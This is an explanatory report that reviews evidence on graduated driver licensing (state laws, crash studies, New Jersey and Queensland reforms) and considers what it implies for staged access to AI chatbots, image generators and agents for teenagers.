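# Staged access to AI for adolescents: lessons from graduated driver licensing

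## What graduated driver licensing is, and what staged AI access would be

Graduated driver licensing (GDL) gives new drivers their freedom in steps. A beginner first drives only with a supervising adult, then alone but not in the riskiest conditions, and finally without special limits. Rebecca Weast, in *Teenagers*, a guide from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), dates the system to New Zealand in 1987 and its first American version to Florida in 1996. Every American state now has some form of it. A newer question is whether companies or governments could take the same approach to artificial intelligence (AI), opening features in steps to people aged about 13 to 17, and whether fewer of them would come to harm.

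People compare AI access to driving because adults have already had to settle a similar problem with young drivers. Cars are useful, most people will end up using one, and beginners crash far more often than other drivers. States let teenagers start driving before adulthood, but in steps, instead of leaving them to learn by trial and error. Decades of crash records let researchers check whether the steps helped. Salam, Arshad and colleagues (2016), in *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents*, pooled five studies of graduated driver licensing (GDL) and estimated a 19% fall in road accidents, though they rated that evidence low in quality.

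### From permit to full licence

Ages and required practice hours differ between states, and Tennessee's are near the middle. A teenager there can get a learner permit at 15, according to IIHS's *Graduated licensing laws* (2024). During this learner stage, she can drive only with an adult beside her. The State of Tennessee's *Types of Issued Licenses* lists the requirements for the next stage. She must be 16 and have held the permit for 180 days, and a parent, guardian or instructor must vouch for 50 hours of practice, ten of them at night. She also can't have more than six penalty points from the 180 days before she applies. Because of the age requirement, someone who gets a permit on her fifteenth birthday spends a full year as a learner.

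In the intermediate stage she may drive unsupervised, but with no more than one passenger and not between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. These limits end after twelve months or when she turns 18, whichever comes first, so the earliest she can drive without them is 17.

California's version has more paperwork and more exceptions. According to the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, a minor needs a driver education course and the signature of a parent who accepts financial responsibility. The supervising adult must be at least 25. For the first year after getting a licence, the minor may not drive between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. or carry passengers under 20 unless a parent or another licensed driver aged 25 or over rides along. But a teenager may drive home from a late shift if she carries a note from her employer, and similar notes cover school events, medical needs and driving close relatives.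 A parent can cancel the licence by filing a form.

The rules vary widely between states. South Dakota lets teenagers drive alone at 14 and a half after driver education, while New Jersey requires them to be 17. Vermont has no night limit, and Florida, Mississippi and North Dakota have no passenger limit. IIHS recommends 70 hours of practice, a permit at 16, a licence at 17, a night limit from 8 p.m. and no teenage passengers. According to the state lists in IIHS's *Graduated licensing calculator*, only New Jersey has the recommended licence age and only Maine requires the 70 hours, so no state meets all of the recommendations.

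### Why the limits fall where they do

New drivers crash for two reasons. They are inexperienced, so they are slow to recognise hazards and may not know how to respond. They are also young, and Weast links youth to speeding and to overrating one's own driving. Drivers aged 16 to 19 crash more than four times as often per mile as drivers aged 20 and over, and the risk is highest in the first months after they get a licence.

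Some conditions multiply that risk. Passengers raise the crash risk of teenage drivers but lower it for drivers aged 30 and over, so the danger comes from combining teenage drivers with passengers. Driving at night also raises teenagers' risk. According to the National Safety Council's *Teen Drivers*, 16- and 17-year-olds make about 10% of their trips between 9 p.m. and midnight but have 19% of their fatal crashes then. A trip in those hours is therefore a little over twice as likely to end in a fatal crash as a trip at any other time.

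Staging could reduce harm by cutting exposure, meaning how much of the risky activity a person does. For example, a teenager who is not driving at midnight cannot crash then. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, lists reducing exposure as one of GDL's two functions, along with reducing risk while beginners gain experience. Exposure limits work immediately and do not depend on learning, but they may stop working as soon as they are lifted. Some of the harm would then only have moved to a later age, which is one form of displacement.

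Staging could also build skill, since the learner stage makes beginners practise where mistakes are less dangerous. This is the most appealing explanation of how GDL works, and probably the one with the most uneven support. The RAC Foundation's *Keeping Young Drivers Safe During Early Licensure* acknowledges that training and supervised practice improve vehicle handling, but adds that novices do not become safe overnight. Weast reviews evaluations of American high school driver education, which show little or no reduction in crashes per licensed driver. Training in skid control seems to increase crash risk, particularly among young men, possibly because it leaves them overconfident.

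GDL also helps because drivers mature before they get a full licence. AAMVA, the association of North American licensing authorities, describes GDL partly as a delay in full licensure. A driver who gets her full licence a year later is a year more mature when the limits end, even if she has learned nothing from the stages. This is the only benefit of GDL that a plain minimum age would provide just as well.

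If graduated driver licensing (GDL) only cuts exposure, 18-year-olds who graduate from a strict system should crash about as often as other drivers with equally little unsupervised experience. If it builds skill, they should crash less often than 18-year-olds who skipped the stages.

### What to divide the crashes by

Whether a law appears to have worked can depend on whether researchers count crashes per resident of a given age, per licensed driver or per mile, because a restriction can change who has a licence and how far people drive. Suppose a state has 100,000 sixteen-year-olds, half of whom hold licences and drive 4,000 miles a year each, and they have 2,000 crashes. The table compares three imaginary reforms that each cut crashes to 1,200.

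| | Crashes per 1,000 residents | Crashes per 1,000 licensed drivers | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reform | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Later licensing: 30,000 drivers, same miles each | 12 | 40 | 10 |
| Night limit: 50,000 drivers, 3,000 miles each | 12 | 24 | 8 |
| Better driving: 50,000 drivers, same miles each | 12 | 24 | 6 |

The reforms had the same effect on crashes per resident, but later licensing did not change the crash rate per mile, because those who still drove were as dangerous as before. Both figures are correct. A parent or a health department cares most about crashes per resident, because avoiding a crash is a gain whatever the reason, while someone who wants to know whether GDL teaches people to drive needs the rate per mile.

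Real figures show the same pattern less neatly. Teaching material from ADTSEA, an American association of driver educators, covers a ten-year period in which fatal crashes among younger teenage drivers fell by 56%, but the rate per licensed driver fell by 51%. The gap implies that about a tenth fewer of them held licences by the end. The IIHS calculator also mixes measures, giving fatal crashes per 100,000 teenagers and collision claims per 100 insured vehicle years, so its two columns do not measure quite the same thing.

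Researchers testing staged AI access would have to choose between measuring harm per adolescent and per hour of chatbot use, just as researchers studying graduated licensing choose between measuring it per teenager and per mile driven. A rule that halves the number of 14-year-olds who use a product will probably lower harm per 14-year-old, but it might not change harm per hour of use.

### The AI features and the teenagers who use them

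An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used to simulate a personal relationship. Character.AI, where users talk to invented or famous characters, is a well-known example. An image generator makes or alters pictures from a written request or a photograph. An AI agent takes actions for its user, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, so its mistakes can cost money or affect other people.

In the autumn of 2025, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*. They found that 64% already used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. More than half had used them for information or schoolwork, and about four in ten had made or edited images or videos with them.

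Later surveys by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's media, gave similar results. Its *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), based on a survey in March 2026, found that 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17 had used a chatbot. It also found that 29% of teenagers used AI daily, though that question covered every kind of AI, including the summaries on search pages. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), Supreet Mann, Common Sense Media's research director, said that 47% of teenagers used AI weekly in their free time.

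Surveys differ widely on how many teenagers use AI for companionship. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that 72% of teenagers had tried one by mid-2025 and that over half used them at least a few times a month. A few months later, Pew found that 16% used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Definitions probably explain much of the gap. Michael Robb, presenting Common Sense Media's survey, defined companions as systems with which a user can chat about anything on their mind, talk through feelings or role-play with fictional characters, which includes a great deal of idle conversation. A rule barring 14-year-olds from "companions" could affect about one teenager in eight or nearly three in four, depending on how it defines the word.

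Most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet Mann reports that 36% of nine-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, so many 13-year-olds would enter a staged system after years of unsupervised practice. The supervising adult that a learner stage relies on is also often absent. About half of parents in Pew's survey said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. Among the chatbot users aged 9 to 17 who told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had shown them something unsuitable, only a third had told a trusted adult.

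### Steps, and how a service would know who is on which

Staged access would give minors AI features in successive tiers, each with its own safeguards. One version might give a 13-year-old a chatbot for schoolwork, add image generation at 15, and at 17 add an agent that asks a parent before spending money. An age gate, by contrast, sets a single age below which a product or feature is unavailable. Tiers can depend on age, experience or both. Driver licensing uses both. Tennessee, for example, requires teenagers to be 16 and to have completed 50 hours of driving practice.

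A licensing office sees proof of identity before it issues a permit. Most online services do not, so they need some form of age assurance, a general term for establishing a user's age or age range. The weakest method is self-declaration, where the user types in a birthday. Age estimation infers age from a physical trait, usually the face. Age prediction infers it from how someone uses an account, such as the topics and hours. Age verification confirms it from a reliable record, such as an identity document or a digital credential. Estimation and prediction are both error-prone, and staged access makes their errors matter more. With boundaries at 13, 15, 17 and 18, every teenager is within a year of one, so an error of one year can easily put someone in the wrong tier.

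### Who has proposed a licence

James Birt, an associate professor at Bond University in Australia, makes the most literal proposal in *Kids need a social media learner's permit*. He wants young people to pass an age-appropriate digital literacy module before they get full access to major social and digital platforms. They would answer questions such as which of several images an AI made, which source looks reliable and why an algorithm might push certain content. Birt expects some children to cheat or rush, but argues that even learning how to pass would make them more aware. He reports no trial of the idea. The evidence from driving is not encouraging either, because a knowledge course resembles driver education, the part of the system with little or no measured effect on crashes.

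The psychologist Jean Twenge borrows a different part of driver licensing, the minimum age. In KQED's *Should Joining Social Media Be Treated Like Getting A Driver’s License?*, she points out that some children might feel ready to drive at 12 and others much later, yet society sets one legal age. She recommends 16 for a first smartphone, and 16 or later for social media. Her proposal has better support in the crash data than Birt's module does, because a higher licensing age is associated with fewer fatal crashes, but like Birt's, it has no intermediate stage.

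Two paediatricians writing in The Conversation object to fixed ages for social media. They say that teenagers favour developmental milestones, which people reach at different ages, since some have no problems at 13 and others still struggle at 17. They also warn that requiring a parent's permission would shut out teenagers in unsupportive families. That concern also applies to any scheme modelled on the learner stage, where a parent usually signs the form and sits in the passenger seat.

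## American state laws: what staged licensing did to teenage crashes

Nobody has run a trial of a digital learner's permit. States didn't adopt graduated driver licensing (GDL) at random either, but they adopted it at different times, which gave researchers a natural experiment, meaning a change in the world that divides people into comparable groups roughly as a trial would. Dee, Grabowski and Morrisey (2005), in *Graduated driver licensing*, counted 38 states with GDL by 2002, six years after Florida adopted the first such law. The rest had followed by 2011, according to NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011). For about fifteen years, a 16-year-old's freedom to drive depended partly on which state she lived in.

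The simplest way to estimate a law's effect is to compare crashes in one state before and after the law, but other things change in the same years. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2014) attributes the long fall in crashes among 16- and 17-year-olds largely to GDL and to the recession of the late 2000s, when young teenagers drove much less. Comparing states with and without a law in the same year avoids this problem, but states differ in their roads, driving distances and drinking habits.

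Most of the better studies combine before-and-after comparisons with comparisons between states. Suppose fatal crashes among 16-year-olds fall from 40 to 28 per 100,000 in states that pass a law, and from 40 to 35 in similar states that don't. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole 30% fall to the law. The other states suggest that the rate would have fallen to 35 anyway, so the law's estimated effect is the drop from 35 to 28, or 20%. This estimate is valid only if crash rates in both groups of states would have followed the same trend without the law. Legislators who tighten licensing may also tighten drink-driving laws, so researchers adjust for those too, and the results depend heavily on which adjustments they choose.

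### The pooled estimates

Nearly every study finds fewer crashes among the youngest drivers. Kelly Russell and colleagues reviewed 34 studies in 2011 for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health evidence. The median fall in crashes among 16-year-olds was 15.5%, according to Temple University's *Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (2019). Salam and colleagues' estimate is close to this, at 19% (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%), but it is based on only five studies. They classed three as before-and-after comparisons and only two as randomised trials, and one of the five showed no benefit.

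Estimates for fatal crashes vary more. The NIH studies estimated a reduction of 8% to 14% among 16- and 17-year-olds. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (McCartt, Teoh and colleagues, 2010) compared state laws graded on an IIHS scale. Fatal crash rates among 15- to 17-year-olds were 30% lower under laws rated good, and 11% lower under laws rated fair, than under laws rated poor.

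Part of this spread comes from differences between state laws, so an average over all of them describes no actual state. NHTSA's *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (2015) notes that the evidence on GDL as a whole is clearer than the evidence on its parts. Part of the spread also comes from the ages that researchers include. The effect is strongest at 16 and fades quickly after that, so an estimate for 16-year-olds alone will show a larger effect than one for all teenagers. For a long time, few researchers checked what happened at 18.

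### Fewer fatal crashes at 16, more at 18

Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall counted drivers aged 16 to 19 in fatal crashes in every state for each quarter from 1986 to 2007, in a paper published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in September 2011. This gave them 4,488 state-quarters for each year of age. They called a programme stronger if it had a learner stage of at least three months followed by limits on both night driving and passengers, and weaker if it had only one of those limits.

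The abstract, reprinted by the State of Connecticut (2011), reports rate ratios, where 1 means no difference from having no GDL. Under stronger programmes the ratio was 0.74 for 16-year-olds (interval 0.65 to 0.84), a 26% reduction. It was 0.91 for 17-year-olds, 1.12 for 18-year-olds (1.01 to 1.23) and 1.05 for 19-year-olds. Only the fall at 16 and the rise at 18 are statistically distinguishable from no change. For all four ages together the ratio was 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03), which is consistent with anything from an 8% fall to a 3% rise.

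Mother Jones' *16-Year-Olds Not As Dangerous As We Thought* (2011) quotes the paper's totals since 1996 as 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds. The manuscript that the three submitted to the journal, which appears in Masten's doctoral thesis, *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems* (2011), covers all the ages. It reports 1,780 fewer fatal crash involvements at 16 and 17 and 1,343 more at 18 and 19, a net reduction of 437 in twelve years, or about 36 a year. By this count, GDL postponed three-quarters of the crashes it seemed to prevent.

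These counts are calculated as if every estimate were exact, though the estimates for 17- and 19-year-olds may be only noise. The counts show the balance fairly well but not its precise size.

The adjustments explain why earlier researchers found a larger benefit. Before adjustment, teenagers under stronger programmes had 30 fatal crash involvements per 100,000 a year, against 47 where none of the main GDL elements existed, a gap of more than a third. The gap shrank to 3% after Masten and his co-authors adjusted for each state's long-term trend, seasons, unemployment, fuel use, traffic laws and adult crash rates.

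### Why 18-year-olds might crash more

One explanation for the rise in crashes at 18 is that some teenagers delay getting a licence. In most states the rules lapse at 18, so someone who dislikes the practice log and the curfew can wait until then and start driving alone without a supervised stage. Masten reports that in California fewer 16- and 17-year-olds held licences after GDL, and more people got them at 18 and 19. The rise in crashes was also smaller at 19 than at 18, as one would expect if it came from late beginners who were gaining experience.

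The other explanation is that teenagers who did go through the stages drove less at 16 and 17, which was the purpose of the limits, and so had driven fewer miles by 18 than earlier 18-year-olds.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If teenagers are delaying getting a licence to avoid the rules, a state can extend the rules to older beginners, as New Jersey does. If the limits reduce practice, extending them would only delay the problem to a later age. National data can't show which explanation is right, because the federal counts of licensed teenagers are unreliable. The AAA Foundation cites an estimate that a third of new young drivers get their licences at 18 or later, but that figure doesn't show how many of them were avoiding GDL, since people also put off driving because they have no car or no money for one.

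Critics have questioned whether the rise is real. Earlier multi-state studies had found only hints of it, and chance could explain each of their results. Vanlaar and colleagues found 8% more deaths among 18-year-old drivers in 2009. McCartt and colleagues found a 3% rise under laws rated fair and a 4% fall under those rated good. Dee and colleagues found slightly fewer deaths among people aged 18 to 20 whose states had GDL three years earlier.

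McCartt and her colleagues also objected to adjusting for state trends. If a state tightened its licensing rules year after year, GDL caused part of its downward trend, so subtracting the trend also subtracts some of the benefit. Masten answered that his data began in 1986, a decade before the first law, so most of each trend came from years without GDL. His answer is good but incomplete, because a straight line through 22 years can still absorb part of a gradual reform. The adjustment also sometimes favored GDL, since long learner stages showed a benefit in his data only after he allowed for separate trends by state and age.

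A later study by Kaafarani and colleagues found no rise after a 2007 licensing law. *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* (Gicquel, Ordonneau and colleagues, 2017) reports that crashes fell by 37% among drivers aged 16 and 17, by 25% among those aged 18 to 20 and by 15% among those aged 25 to 29. If the oldest group shows what would have happened without the law, the 18- to 20-year-olds still had about 12% fewer crashes than expected. But the law came just before the recession, which may have kept more teenagers than 27-year-olds off the road. The study also covers only one law, while Masten's covered 51 jurisdictions.

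However, *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* notes that Fell and colleagues also found higher fatal crash rates at 18 under strong programmes. A modest rise at 18 seems more likely than not, but its size is uncertain. The fall at 16 is much better established because it appears whichever method is used.

### Postponed harm in a small example

Invented numbers make the dispute easier to follow. Suppose the risk of a crash depends only on how long a person has driven alone, and that 1,000 drivers have 80 crashes in their first year, 50 in their second and 40 in each later year. One group starts driving alone at 16, while the other waits until 18 and learns nothing useful in the meantime.

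| Age | Crashes if 1,000 people start at 16 | Crashes if they start at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80 | 0 |
| 17 | 50 | 0 |
| 18 | 40 | 80 |
| 19 | 40 | 50 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 21 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 290 | 210 |

A researcher who looked only at 16- and 17-year-olds would report that the delay had eliminated crashes, while one who looked only at 18-year-olds would report that it had doubled them. Up to age 21, the late starters have 80 fewer crashes, but only because they drove for two fewer years. After four years of driving, each group has had 210 crashes.

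The delay did not reduce the beginner's penalty, the 50 extra crashes above the experienced rate in the first two years of driving. The early group had these extra crashes at 16 and 17, and the late group had them at 18 and 19. If people become more careful with age whether or not they drive, the penalty would be smaller for an 18-year-old beginner, who would have fewer than 80 crashes in her first year. A supervised stage could also reduce the penalty if it taught beginners some of what they would otherwise learn in their first year of driving alone, so that they started with a lower crash rate.

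### Fewer teenagers on the road, or better drivers

To tell whether GDL works by making teenagers drive less or drive more safely, researchers need to know how much teenagers drive, and nobody records that by state and month. *Behavioral Impact of Graduated Driver Licensing on Teenage Driving Risk and Exposure* (Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway, 2008) estimates it from which drivers collide with each other, using a method that Steven Levitt and Jack Porter devised to study drunk drivers.

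The method has two unknowns. N is the number of teenage drivers on the road for each adult driver, and θ is how likely a teenager is to cause a crash compared with an adult. If drivers of all ages mix freely, two-car crashes occur in the proportions N²θ between two teenagers, N(1 + θ) between a teenager and an adult, and 1 between two adults. A fall in the number of teenage drivers therefore changes the mix of crashes differently from a fall in their risk of causing one. The table starts from one teenage driver for every five adults, with each teenager three times as likely as an adult to cause a crash.

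| | Two teenagers | Teenager and adult | Two adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 120 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Half as many teenagers driving | 30 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Same number, half as risky | 60 | 500 | 1,000 |

Crashes between two teenage drivers fall by three-quarters if half of them stop driving, but only by half if all of them keep driving and each becomes half as risky.

Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway studied all police-reported two-car crashes, most of them nonfatal, in twelve states between 1990 and 2005. Graduated licensing reduced the number of drivers aged 15 to 17 on the road, relative to adults, by 5% in the daytime and by 16% between 9 p.m. and 5 a.m. It had no detectable effect on how risky those drivers were. Laws without a night limit did not change the number of teenage drivers at any hour. As expected, the effect shrank when they included 18- and 19-year-olds, whom the rules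 do not cover.

The most persuasive evidence is the time of day at which crashes fell. Better driving should reduce crashes by day as well as at night, whereas a curfew mainly reduces driving at night.

Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway's assumption about how drivers mix on the road is shakier. The average state in their data had 714 crashes a year between two teenagers, 10,074 between a teenager and an adult, and 88,320 between two adults. Under their formula, the last two figures imply at most about 290 crashes between two teenagers, however risky teenage drivers are. The actual number was two and a half times that, probably because teenagers drive to the same schools and parties at the same hours. Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway reduced the problem by analysing each hour separately and weekends apart from weekdays, and their results barely changed when they used coarser divisions or separated cities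 from countryside. But dividing crashes by hour or city cannot separate those in a school car park from those on the street outside. They may therefore have found no change in risk partly because their method is poor at detecting one.

The working paper also reported, as a preliminary result, that drivers aged 18 to 20 who had grown up under GDL appeared 25% less risky at night than those who had not. That result is absent from the published version, which found driving no better after exposure to GDL than without it. Masten's figures for 18-year-olds fit the published version better. Neither study shows that the stages produced safer adult drivers, which was part of the purpose of GDL.

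### Which parts have measured effects

Because states combined the rules differently, researchers can also try to estimate the effect of each rule. Masten did this for fatal crashes in the same years, holding the other rules constant. The table gives the percentage change in the fatal crash rate for one demanding version of each rule, compared with having no such rule or, for permit age, with issuing permits before 15. An asterisk marks results that chance is unlikely to explain.

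| Rule | Age 16 | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit at 16 | −12% | −7% | +20% | −13% |
| Learner stage of 9 to 12 months | −26%* | −17%* | −15% | +7% |
| 50 to 60 hours of supervised practice | +2% | +5% | +20%* | +16%* |
| Night limit from 10 p.m. or earlier | −19%* | −3% | −3% | +14% |
| One young passenger at most, for 6 months or more | −20%* | −12%* | −1% | +3% |

Of the licensing rules, a long learner stage has the best support. A stage of nine to twelve months went with large reductions in crashes at 16 and 17 and no reliable rise later. When Masten pooled all four ages, it was the only rule with a reliable benefit, a 12% reduction. A licensing office can enforce it without police or parents by refusing to issue the next licence early. Stages of five or six months had weaker effects, and shorter ones had none. McCartt and colleagues found no clear benefit from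 longer stages, which Masten attributes to their not adjusting for state trends.

**Passenger limits.** Allowing one young passenger seems to work, but allowing none had no reliable effect in Masten's data. This is surprising, since driving alone ought to be safest. Masten suggests that teenagers more often obey a rule they find reasonable than a strict one, and that a total ban may put more teenage drivers on the road because friends can't ride together. McCartt and colleagues instead found the largest reductions in crashes where the law allowed no passengers. Both found that some limit helps, but they disagree on how strict it should be.

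**Night limits.** Only limits starting by 10 p.m. reliably reduced fatal crashes among 16-year-olds. The apparent benefit of later limits was mostly among 18-year-olds, whom most curfews no longer cover, so it is hard to believe the curfews caused it. Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway's evidence on who is on the road after dark supports night limits more firmly than these figures do.

**Permit age.** McCartt and colleagues found lower fatal crash rates the longer a state delayed the permit or the licence. Masten's estimates for a permit age of 16 also show lower rates among drivers aged 16 and 17, but chance could explain them. The estimates also hint at a higher rate at 18, which would be consistent with a late start encouraging some people to wait until the rules no longer apply.

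He did estimate that delaying the full licence until around 17 prevented about 4,200 fatal crash involvements in twelve years. This is nearly ten times the net saving he and his co-authors credited to whole GDL programmes, so it can't be taken at face value. The rules overlap and prevent some of the same crashes. The estimate also depends heavily on a drop in crashes among 19-year-olds, which he could not explain, and he also found more crashes among 17-year-olds.

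No practice requirement, whether under 20 hours or as many as 60, reduced fatal crashes at any of the four ages studied. Across all four ages, states that required 50 to 60 hours had fatal crash rates 11% higher. Masten suspected an error and repeated the analysis for drivers aged 40 to 59, whom the rule can't affect. If something else about those states had raised crashes, the older drivers' rates should have been higher too, but for the 50- to 60-hour rule they were not. He still doubted that practice was harmful, and suggested that parents might give as much practice as they think necessary and sign the form regardless of the hours required.

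Newer evidence supports that reading. A project that recorded how teenagers drive, summarised by GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, found that those who practised more under supervision had fewer crashes. Many never reached the 45 hours required of them, which suggests that the hours required by law are a bad measure of the hours driven. The project's report, from the National Academies (2025), found more hard braking at night and on unfamiliar routes, and suggests that varied routes early on could improve safety. None of this proves that practice prevents crashes, because families who practise a lot probably differ in other ways.

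### What driver education adds

Driver training courses did little to prevent crashes in the evaluations that Weast reviewed, and randomised trials support that finding, even though many beginners' crashes seem to reflect a lack of skill. *Variation in Young Driver Training Requirements by State* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2024) cites research attributing three-quarters of young novices' crashes to driver error, mostly failures to notice a hazard or respond to it.

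*Is driver education contributing towards road safety?* (Akbari, Lankarani and colleagues, 2021) summarises seven systematic reviews covering 83 interventions. Courses improved driving knowledge, confidence and performance, but did not reduce crashes or injuries. One of the reviews pooled three randomised trials of school courses and found a crash ratio of 1.03 for pupils who took them, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.08. Another found no convincing evidence of fewer crashes in nine studies of high school courses, and some evidence of more.

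The likely reason is that a course helps teenagers get a licence sooner. Even if each pupil drove a little better, more of them would be driving at 16, when the risk is highest, and the extra driving could cancel the gain. Training people who already have licences has done no better. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* (Fisa, Musukuma and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 35 systematic reviews and found no evidence that such courses prevent crashes.

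Some recent results are more encouraging, although they don't separate the effects of training from those of other rules. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed 136,643 people aged 16 to 24. Applicants under 18, who had to complete both GDL and formal training, did better in the licence test than older applicants, who were exempt from both. Better test results do not show that the younger group crashed less, however, and people who apply at 16 may have more family support and easier access to a car.

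A trial under way in Pennsylvania, which doesn't require formal lessons, is designed to isolate the effect of training. According to its protocol, *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (December 2025), the researchers will randomly assign 999 learners aged 16 and 17 to professional lessons on the road, an online course in spotting hazards, or, as the control, an online course on general vehicle safety. All of them go through the same learner stage, and the researchers will follow their crash risk for six months after they get their licences.

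## New Jersey and Queensland: older beginners and enforcement

Most American states stop applying graduated driver licensing (GDL) at 18, which gives some teenagers a reason to wait until then to get a license and may help explain why fatal crashes rose at that age. New Jersey applies its rules to beginners up to 21, and the Australian state of Queensland applies most of its rules to beginners up to 25. Their crash records help show whether staged licensing works for adults who are new to driving. Researchers in New Jersey have also measured how often novices follow the restrictions, which can't be learned from crash totals.

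### Queensland's 2007 reform

Queensland has had staged licensing since July 1999. In July 2007 its government made the system stricter, mainly for novices under 25. It doubled the minimum learner stage to twelve months but lowered the learner age from 16 and a half to 16, so a teenager could still drive alone at 17. Learners had to log 100 hours of supervised practice, ten of them at night. Each of the first ten hours with a professional instructor counted as three, so a learner could meet the requirement with 80 hours of actual driving.

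The intermediate stage, which Queensland calls provisional, lasts three years for the youngest drivers. In the first year they may carry only one passenger under 21 between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., not counting family, and may not use a phone even hands-free. They may not drive high-powered cars during any of the three years. Novices face suspension at four penalty points, compared with twelve for other drivers. Instead of suspension, they can choose a year of near-perfect driving, but then they may not drive between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m.

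Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues (2018), in *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*, evaluated the reform with an interrupted time series. Researchers use this design when a change takes effect everywhere on the same day, which leaves no unaffected region to compare with. They plot the outcome month by month for years on both sides of the change and test whether the line jumps or bends at that date. In simplified form, the model is:

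log(crash rate) = a + b·t + c·G + d·(t × G)

Here t is the number of months from the reform, and G is 0 before it and 1 after it. The coefficient b is the existing trend, c is any sudden jump, and d is the change in slope. Novices came under the stricter rules gradually, as each new intake started to drive, so the reform's effect should mostly have appeared in d. Injury crashes fit this pattern, with no sudden drop in July 2007 but a flat trend that turned downwards.

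Other changes around the same time could also have affected the crash trend, and the global recession began soon after the reform. Senserrick and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for fully licensed drivers aged 25 to 29, whom the new rules did not cover. The table shows the yearly change in each group's crashes after the reform.

| | All injury crashes | Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone |
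|---|---|---|
| All novices, per licence | −13.1% | −5.4% |
| Intermediate drivers only, per licence | −9.3% | −3.6% |
| Fully licensed drivers aged 25 to 29, per licence | −6.7% | −2.4% |
| Novices' share of all crashes | −3.0% | no clear change |

The first row probably overstates the reform's effect. A longer learner stage means more learners at any one time, and supervised learners rarely crash, so the average novice would look safer even if nobody drove better. The second row avoids this problem, but crashes among the 25- to 29-year-olds were falling too. At these rates, for every 100 crashes at the start, intermediate drivers would have had 61 after five years and the older group would have had 71. If intermediate drivers' crashes would otherwise have fallen as fast as the older group's, the reform had cut their injury crashes by about 13% by mid-2012.

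That estimate is uncertain, because the margins of error around the two trends overlap. The recession may also have cut driving more in the younger group, and nobody had reliable figures for miles driven. Some of the older group had come through the new system themselves and may have been safer for it, which would bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

Senserrick and colleagues think the limit on night passengers contributed most, because novices' night crashes fell by 15.9% a year and their crashes with passengers by 13.5%. The second figure is close to the fall in all novice crashes, so it is weak evidence of an effect specific to passengers. Crashes involving alcohol fell fastest, by 18.6% a year, although the alcohol rule for young novices did not change in 2007. Novices may have drunk less because they had fewer friends in the car at night, or something other than licensing may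 have caused the fall.

Senserrick and colleagues found no significant difference in the age at which teenagers reached the intermediate stage before and after the rules became stricter, which suggests that the rules didn't lead them to put off driving. Waiting for the under-25 rules to lapse would have taken years, and few people seem to have done so. The comparison can't show how many gave up on getting a licence altogether.

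Novices in Queensland still crash far more than other drivers. In 2015, intermediate drivers and riders aged 16 to 24 held 5.2% of licences but were involved in crashes that caused 21.8% of road deaths. The system would rate only "fair" by American standards because it restricts passengers only late at night and lets most novices drive alone at any hour.

### New Jersey's rules up to 21

A New Jersey teenager can get a learner permit at 16 if she enrols in driver training, and at 17 otherwise. Nobody may drive alone before 17. According to the New Jersey Motor Vehicle Commission's *First Driver License/ID*, anyone under 21 must complete six months of supervised driving, including 50 hours of practice, ten of them in the dark. Beginners over 21 need only three months. Everyone then spends a year on a probationary licence. According to a State of New Jersey brochure, probationary drivers may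 not drive between 11:01 p.m. and 5 a.m., and may carry only one passenger unless a parent or guardian is in the car or the passengers are the driver's own children. The passenger limit does not apply to drivers over 21.

New Jersey's system seems to reduce crashes among 18-year-olds. *Comparison of older and younger novice driver crash rates* (2017) provides the best evidence on the age at which staged licensing should end. It tracked 1,034,835 people for up to four years after they got their first New Jersey licence between 2006 and 2014. In their first three months, beginners aged 21 and over crashed more than experienced drivers of the same age, but much less than beginners aged 17 to 20, even though the younger group drove under stricter limits. The older beginners' crash rates also fell less steeply over the first year, so staged licensing would have had less extra risk from inexperience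 to reduce.

Beginners aged 18 to 20 had the highest first-year rate of crashes with two or more passengers, so the passenger limit addresses a risk at those ages. The researchers concluded that the evidence supports New Jersey's rules for 17- to 20-year-olds. They found no compelling case for more rules at 21 to 24 and no sign that they were needed at 25 and over. They also thought starting the night limit at 9 p.m. might help, because younger novices' crashes between 9 and 11 p.m. fell quickly as they gained experience.

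This weakens the case for Queensland's higher cut-off but isn't conclusive, because people who first get a licence at 23 may differ from those who get one at 17 in ways that aren't in licence records, such as having driven in another country.

### A sticker on the number plate

In May 2010 New Jersey became the first American state to require new drivers to label their cars. Permit holders and probationary drivers under 21 must display a small red reflective decal on both number plates or pay a $100 fine. The rule, known as Kyleigh's Law after a teenager who died in a 2006 crash, was meant to help police enforce the restrictions on young drivers, because officers can't easily tell from outside a car whether the driver is 17 or 22.

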